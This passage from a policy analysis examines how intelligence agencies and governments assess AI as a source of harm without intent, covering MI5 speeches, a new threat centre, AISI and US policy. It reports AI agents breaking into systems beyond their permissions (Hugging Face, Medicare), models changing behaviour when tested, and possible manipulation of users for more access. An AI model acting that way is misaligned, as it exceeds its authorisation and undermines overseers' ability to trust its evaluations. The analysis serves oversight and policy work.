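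The line between the first two is at $1.4 billion. It comes from a 2011 assessment by the US government, which treated a cyber attack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and the researchers adjusted the figure for inflation. They put the top of the scale at $550 trillion. Because the costs vary so widely, they use logarithms:

Score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

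On this scale, a cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $1.4 billion scores 62. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points, so a $14 billion disaster scores only 69. Readers could easily think it is only slightly worse than the $1.4 billion one.

The least costly of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, which gives it a score of 71, so none of them is a deviation. But analysts have so far seen only deviations. The break-in at Hugging Face and the Amazon agent's 13-hour outage would almost certainly both be deviations, and the scale does little to distinguish between them.

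The second axis doesn't add much yet either. Stix and colleagues had too little information to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for it as for severity. All 12 scenarios therefore lie on a diagonal line. Under this method, a power cut that engineers end within a day would get the same scores as an agent that does minor damage for years because nobody can remove it from the internet, if each cost $2 billion. Emergency planners would prepare for the two very differently. The researchers accept that cost may not be the best measure and invite others to improve on it.

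The grades describe how bad an event would be if it happened. Stix and colleagues deliberately do not estimate how likely any scenario is, which leaves the threat term in the wider risk equation without a value.

Their practical advice is on firmer ground. It concerns what people give an AI system, which an organisation can find out and change:

- deployment context, meaning what the system is for and where it operates;
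- affordances, meaning the ways it could affect the world, such as an internet connection or an email account;
- permissions, meaning what it is authorised to do with them.

A hospital that uses an agent to schedule operations could let it read the list of free beds but not alter prescriptions. That limits the harm whether the agent is misaligned or malfunctions, so the hospital does not have to determine which is happening. Stix and colleagues treat both as possible triggers for loss of control.

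The list of permissions is reliable only while the system stays within it. An assessor who relied on the intended design of OpenAI's test would have concluded that the agents could not organise. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems might also manipulate users into granting them more access. An assessor who sets capability aside at the start will therefore have to consider it later to judge whether the restrictions will hold. Stix and colleagues also expect commercial and strategic pressure to widen permissions over time, because an agent with few permissions is of little use to its owner.

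### Planning against the capability

Defence planners sometimes avoid the question of intent by preparing for what an attacker could do, regardless of who it is. The best-known example is the US Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001), which officials had largely finished before the attacks of 11 September. During the 1990s, the Pentagon had sized its forces to fight two major regional wars at nearly the same time, usually imagined as being against Iraq and North Korea. The review called this approach "threat-based" and proposed a "capabilities-based" one. It argued that the United States could not know which countries or groups it would have to fight decades later, but could anticipate how they might fight.

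This approach is attractive for AI because it doesn't require a theory of machine intent. A company that repairs a flaw in its software blocks a Russian spy, a teenage hacker or a stray AI agent from using it. If Hugging Face had closed the weaknesses that OpenAI's agents used, it would not have needed to understand their interest in a scorer. AI developers already reason partly this way when they base safeguards on what a model can do.

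The method resembles the worst-case approach, since capability determines the threat in both. But planners who use it do not have to believe that anyone is hostile. They can prepare for an attack on the electricity grid without accusing anyone of planning one, which avoids some of the mutual suspicion that Singer described.

The drawback of assessing capability alone is that all equally capable systems look equally dangerous. Suppose two models each succeed in 60 per cent of the break-ins they attempt. One attempts a break-in in 1 of every 100 runs, and the other in 1 of every 100,000. Over a million runs, the first would complete about 6,000 break-ins and the second about 6. An assessor who considered only capability would give them the same rating, and a developer would get no credit for making the second model much safer.

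When only one company has a model that can break into a well-defended network, officials can watch that model closely. Once dozens of models can do it, including some that anyone can download, an assessor needs another way to decide which to examine first. Paul Davis, a RAND Corporation analyst who helped develop capabilities-based planning, included in its definition the need to choose within a budget. Without a budget limit, planners can justify almost any purchase by imagining somebody who might have a weapon it would counter.

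### Whether threats can change its behaviour

Governments estimate intent partly because they hope to change it. Researchers at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, have argued that deterrence assumes an adversary able to respond to threats. A threat of retaliation works only if the opponent understands it, cares about what it would lose, and believes it will be spared if it holds back. The Soviet leadership met these conditions, but it is not clear that an AI agent does.

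Analysts could instead ask whether a system's behaviour changes when the consequences do. To test this, evaluators could warn some agents that any break-in will end the run and make them fail the task, give others no warning, and compare how often each group attempts a break-in. A lower rate among the warned agents would show that the warning deterred break-ins in that setting, regardless of what happened inside the model.

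It would be less clear how far to rely on the result. An agent that holds back because it expects to be caught may not hold back where nobody is watching, just as drivers who slow down for speed cameras may speed elsewhere. The police know roughly what drivers want and where they will speed, but an evaluator may not know a new model's goals or where it would stop holding back.

Deterrence theorists also distinguish punishment from denial, in which the defender makes an attack unlikely to succeed. Denial can work even if the adversary does not fear punishment. An agent looking for the quickest way to finish a task may give up on a blocked route, although it may then try another. Where officials doubt that a system can respond to threats, denial is the safer choice, and they must again rely on permissions and on defences against known capabilities.

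### The proposals compared

These proposals compete less than they seem to because they address different parts of the risk equation. Bollinger and colleagues describe the threat, Stix and colleagues grade consequences and restrict what a system can reach, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues track whether the danger is growing. An agency could use all three. But unlike a measurement of propensity, none of them gives an analyst a number to multiply by capability.

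| Proposal | Substitute for intent | Evidence needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Behaviour of the whole system, including the people around it | How the organisation adopts, oversees and uses AI | Gives no way to assess a particular system's intent |
| Bollinger and colleagues | An assumed goal: preserving itself and its aims, or meeting assigned measures | Traces of the agent's activity, its instructions and its developer's records | The goal is an assumption, and the July 2026 break-in fitted neither profile |
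| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Seven warning behaviours and a scale from 0 to 5 | Documented incidents in tests and real use | Some indicators require a judgement of intent, and incidents can fit several levels |
| Stix and colleagues | Severity and persistence, with limits on context, affordances and permissions | Cost estimates and a list of what the system can reach | Gives no likelihoods, and a capable system may get round its limits |
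| Capabilities-based planning | Nothing; planners prepare for the capability, whoever has it | Tests of what systems can do | Equally capable systems look equally dangerous |
| Deterrence, as discussed at Los Alamos | Whether the system responds to threats | Tests that vary the consequences of misbehaving | Good behaviour under threat may last only while someone is watching |

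## What intelligence services and governments have done

Ministers already ask officials how dangerous AI is, so officials cannot wait for researchers to agree on a substitute for intent. Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, has addressed harm from AI itself in two consecutive annual speeches.

### Two speeches by the head of MI5

McCallum gave the first speech on 16 October 2025, according to MI5's *News and Speeches*. McCallum (2025) discussed AI near the end of *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, after terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. He first described AI as a tool that terrorists, hostile states and MI5 were all using. MI5 staff used it to find the one photograph among many that showed a gun, or a phrase that revealed an assassination plot. He then said MI5 also had to think about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

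"Artificial intelligence may never 'mean' us harm," McCallum said, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. The published text puts "mean" in inverted commas, presumably because he doubted that the word applied. Someone applying the capability-and-intent formula strictly would have concluded that AI without intent is not a threat. McCallum instead treated AI as a hazard, which can cause harm without intent. He did not say how MI5 would estimate the likelihood of harm without considering intent.

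He gave the second speech on 13 October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. LBC reports that he distinguished "the potential risks posed by AI itself" from misuse by human adversaries, and linked those risks to what researchers call the alignment problem, the difficulty of building AI that pursues the goals its developers want. He said people had no experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are". He called this novel and said MI5 was giving it serious attention.

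In 2025 he had spoken of "systems" that might cause harm. Threat assessors use "actor" for whoever has the capability and the intent, and "smarter" describes capability, so his language had moved closer to the formula. He still did not address intent by saying what such an actor would want, and not knowing this is part of the alignment problem. The choice of one word may not mean much, especially in a sentence he meant to be simple.

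The stress on an AI's intelligence is more questionable. An AI system can cause harm without outthinking anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had misunderstood how their test worked, and Amazon's coding agent had too much access. Officials who watch for a superhuman opponent may pay too little attention to capable systems that make mistakes.

According to Rediff, McCallum also said that in 30 years at MI5 he had received reports of "untold thousands of threats" and learned to judge soberly how credible and urgent they were. That experience is a good reason to take him seriously on terrorists, but it is less help with AI itself, because those threats came from people and he had just said that nobody has any experience of non-human ones.

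### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

In the 2026 speech McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. Constantin (2026), in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, reports that it sits inside MI5 and is the third centre of its kind there, after those for terrorism and for threats from states. It draws on experts from three other bodies:

- the AI Security Institute (AISI);
- the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime;
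- the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations defend their networks.

The centre will produce "all-source" assessments, in which analysts combine secret reports with technical and public evidence. McCallum said its job was to "separate the bluster from the realities". That aim is sensible because AI companies advertise their products' power and critics sometimes exaggerate the danger.

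MI5 appears not to have published a method for the centre, so outsiders do not know whether it will grade threats, what it will count as evidence, or how it will assess an AI system that causes harm nobody intended. The centre's members are best suited to assessing misuse, because MI5 and the National Crime Agency know a good deal about people who mean harm, and the National Cyber Security Centre sees the attacks those people make. AISI is the only partner that regularly measures how often models break their instructions, so the centre's ability to assess AI itself as a source of harm will probably depend on how much weight its analysts give to AISI's results.

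The terrorism centre's method would need changes before anyone could use it to assess AI agents. In June 2026, an analyst applying MI5's four factors for terrorism to OpenAI's agents would have found great capability but no intention to attack Hugging Face, because the agents had not yet formed one. The analyst could have learned more from the design of OpenAI's test, including how many of its tasks were impossible. OpenAI would have had to share that information, since little of it would have come from informers or intercepted messages.

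Asked how the centre would work, McCallum said it would give government "a single version of the truth", according to Politico Europe, which Constantin cites. Without it, departments might offer ministers competing views. Ministers need advice they can act on, but agreement can hide how little their advisers know. Suppose one department puts the chance of a serious loss-of-control incident this year at 1 per cent and another puts it at 20. If the centre averages the two, it reports 10.5 per cent, a figure neither department believes. The minister would learn more from hearing why they disagree, which is perhaps over whether laboratory tests predict how models behave in real use.

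British intelligence has made a related mistake before. Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons found that the government's public dossier had left out warnings about how limited the evidence was. The centre will need to include many such warnings in its assessments of AI, and will face much the same pressure to sound certain.

### The AI Security Institute's two jobs

In February 2025, the British government renamed AISI from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at a security conference in Munich. SecurityInformed reports that the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and that Kyle expected its expertise to help protect Britain from people who would use AI against the country. The government also set up a team at the institute to study criminal misuse of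 AI.

Kyle's statement describes people as the threat, but the institute's work has been broader. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that began with about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes some staff studying whether models recognise that they are in a test and change their behaviour, and others measuring how quickly models can attack a company's network. The first group's research has nothing to do with hostile users, but it bears on whether anyone can trust the second group's results.

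The institute has also grown closer to the intelligence agencies. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, and Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* judged that his appointment seemed to cement the institute's focus on national security. Beaumont's background might push the institute towards work on misuse, but it could equally help its findings on model behaviour reach people in government who usually read about espionage.

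In its review of the year, AISI says it ran several exercises and briefings with national security partners in 2025 to prepare for new AI capabilities. It also quotes McCallum's call in October 2025 to think deeply about the years ahead. Exercises suit this problem because officials can practise shutting down a system and warning hospitals before anyone knows why the system misbehaved, although exercises cannot show how likely the scenario is.

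AISI has no power to regulate. If it finds that a model often attacks systems it was not instructed to attack, it can tell the developer, ministers and the public, but it cannot stop the model's release. That limits what a better threat assessment can achieve. By contrast, the police can make arrests when MI5 judges a terrorist plot credible.

The House of Lords Library, which briefs peers, describes loss of control without asking about intent. Its briefing includes McCallum's 2025 remarks in a passage on autonomous AI. It says experts have identified theoretical ways in which people could lose control, but that it is uncertain how likely this is or how serious it would be. An ordinary risk assessment covers both likelihood and severity. Leaving both open is honest, but it gives a minister no way to compare loss of control with a flood or a cyber attack.

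### The United States

American officials acknowledged that AI could cause harm without hostile intent before McCallum did. In November 2023, the United States, China and more than 20 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in England. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named both misuse and problems of control as sources of risk.

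A few days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that required developers to report on their most powerful models. It defined the models of concern by three dangerous abilities. Two of them, helping unskilled people obtain weapons of mass destruction and enabling powerful cyber attacks, mainly concern misuse. The third was the ability to evade human control through deception, which officials could establish without showing that a model intended to do so.

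President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That June his administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control was not among the examples. The word "demonstrable" suggests it was left out for a reason that has little to do with intent. Evaluators could already show a model helping with a cyber attack, but most evidence about loss of control then came from artificial tests. That reason is weaker after the incidents of 2026.

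The US intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment of March 2025, their main public report on threats to the country, treats AI mostly as something adversaries build or use. This fits the traditional model of capability and intent. The assessment says that China aims to overtake the United States as the leading AI power by 2030, and that the Chinese military probably plans to use language models to spread false news and imitate people.

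The 2025 edition has chapters on drug traffickers, terrorists and other criminals, then on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and finally on how those states cooperate. A danger with no adversary behind it has no obvious place in that structure, so its omission was almost inevitable. The 2024 edition had sections on disruptive technology, health and the environment, which shows that the agencies know how to assess such dangers. Their use of capability and intent therefore cannot by itself explain why they left them out a year later. A new administration with different priorities is a likelier cause.

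The legal definition of foreign intelligence also constrains the agencies, because it refers to foreign governments, organisations and persons. A model that a company trains and runs in California is none of these. If it escaped its developer's control, the agencies would have a clear role only once foreign servers, victims or governments became involved.

### Hostile act, accident or corporate failure

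Officials who learn that an AI agent has broken into a computer system have to decide what kind of event it was. Their decision largely determines who investigates and what the investigators look for.

| Treated as | Main question | Who usually asks it |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile act | Who did this, and what do they want? | Police and intelligence agencies |
| An accident | What combination of causes produced it? | Safety investigators |
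| A corporate failure | Should the company have prevented it? | Regulators, courts and legislators |

In Australia, an OpenAI agent gained access to the portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In response, legislators held a hearing about OpenAI's conduct, treating the case at least partly as a corporate failure. The risk to patients' records would have been the same if a foreign intelligence service had gained this access, but Australians would then have expected their security agencies to identify the service and the government to consider sanctions or expulsions.

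British legislators have also questioned OpenAI. On the day McCallum gave his second speech, its witness told a committee of MPs that more rogue AI incidents might come to light, saying "I cannot assure the committee" otherwise. This kind of evidence is useful to MPs because they can ask what an agent's developer knew, what safeguards it had and why they failed without first establishing whether the agent intended anything.

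After agents in one of its hacking tests targeted real people and organisations, AISI described the incident under the heading "unsanctioned agent behaviour". The phrase means that nobody had authorised what the agents did, and it leaves open whether they meant harm. AISI published its findings and its response, as an airline might after a near miss. This approach treats the event most like an accident, although AISI was investigating itself.

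None of these bodies seems to have treated the AI system as an enemy. That was reasonable, since they had little reason in any of the incidents to suspect hostility towards the victims. They also had no evidence of a person directing the agents, unlike Anthropic in the GTG-1002 case. But these are only three cases, and legislators and a testing institute were never likely to declare a hostile act. MI5 may have reached other conclusions in private.

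Criminal law also gives officials a reason to avoid the first row of the table. Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic hacking offence only if they intend to gain access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a person in law, and its developer may not have intended the break-in or known about it. Other offences and civil claims might still apply, for instance if the developer was negligent, which does not require an intention to harm.

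Treating an incident as a corporate failure gives the company a reason to say little, because it expects blame, and lawyers will concentrate on what it should have done. For air crashes, Britain has a separate Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which aims to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame and can require evidence from airlines and manufacturers. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, had to work on OpenAI's terms. A parliamentary committee can embarrass a company into disclosing more, but it lacks the time and staff to work through the records of thousands of agents.

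### Does the formula steer officials towards misuse?

Most official statements on AI and national security devote more space to misuse than to AI itself. One explanation is that officials applying the formula look for an actor with capability and intent, find no intent in software, and turn to the terrorists and spies who might use it. If so, they would neglect AI as a source of harm however capable it became.

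The amount of space a speech gives to autonomous AI is poor evidence for this. McCallum's 2025 remarks on the subject took up about 150 words of a speech of more than 2,500, but he had much else to report. MI5 was investigating 35 per cent more people for state threat activity than a year earlier, and had tracked more than 20 potentially lethal plots backed by Iran. The National Cyber Security Centre was also busy. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that it managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and believed that states were behind about three-quarters of them.

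An agency could neglect harm that AI systems cause on their own without using the capability-and-intent formula. If it received 990 credible reports of people misusing AI and 10 of AI systems causing harm on their own, and gave each report equal time, it would spend 99 per cent of that time on misuse. To show that the formula was responsible, one would need evidence that officials gave a danger less attention than equally common and serious dangers because it lacked intent.

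People outside government also concentrate on misuse. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats*, Farah Pandith welcomed the new assessment centre as a response to propaganda such as an AI-generated news anchor made by supporters of Islamic State. Because she works on extremism, she discussed AI "in the hands of bad actors" and not the risks from AI itself. News organisations differed in how they presented AI. CNN's *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) said AI could strengthen states and terrorists, while Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) listed AI as a threat alongside them.

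Officials' explanations of their reasoning provide better evidence. In his 2025 speech, McCallum said that after an appalling violent crime it can be hard to tell whether the attacker was a terrorist or worked for a state, "and thus a national security matter", or acted from a private grievance or mental disturbance. Motive decides whether the case belongs to MI5, even though the victims' injuries may be identical. This is direct evidence that MI5 treats intent as a necessary condition, at least when it sorts crimes committed by people.

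The law gives MI5 some reason to favour cases that involve intent. The Security Service Act 1989 gives MI5 the job of protecting national security, "in particular" against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, foreign agents and actions intended to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy. These are all things people do on purpose. "In particular" leaves room for other threats, so the Act does not forbid MI5 to work on AI that nobody is directing. But a manager with too few staff will find it easier to justify a case that involves a listed threat.

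McCallum's other remarks suggest that officials do not apply the formula strictly. He conceded that AI might never mean harm but argued that it still deserved attention. A year later he warned more prominently about AI itself and said MI5 was studying it, although nobody had shown in the meantime that AI systems were hostile. Their capabilities had grown, and several had caused incidents. If MI5 had been multiplying capability by an intent of zero, neither change would have affected its assessment. The Bletchley Declaration likewise recognised unintentional harm, and Britain's National Risk Register rates pandemics without considering motive.

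This evidence better fits a weaker version of the claim, in which intent seems to affect which officials handle a danger, and with what methods, more than whether anyone in government notices it. MI5 can see that autonomous AI may be dangerous, but its informers, intercepts and legal powers are all designed for use against people with motives. Caseload, legal remits, staff expertise and the greater ease of measuring misuse could each produce the same emphasis on misuse even if the formula had no influence.

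Researchers could test the formula's influence directly by randomly assigning trained analysts to two groups and giving both the same file on a capable AI agent that has misbehaved in tests. One group would fill in a form with boxes for capability and intent, and the other a form with boxes for capability and likelihood of harm. Each analyst would then decide whether the case deserved further work. If the first group dropped it more often, the form would be the likely reason. A study of real decisions, like Yarhi-Milo's archival work on the Cold War, will have to wait until agencies release their files on AI, which could take decades.
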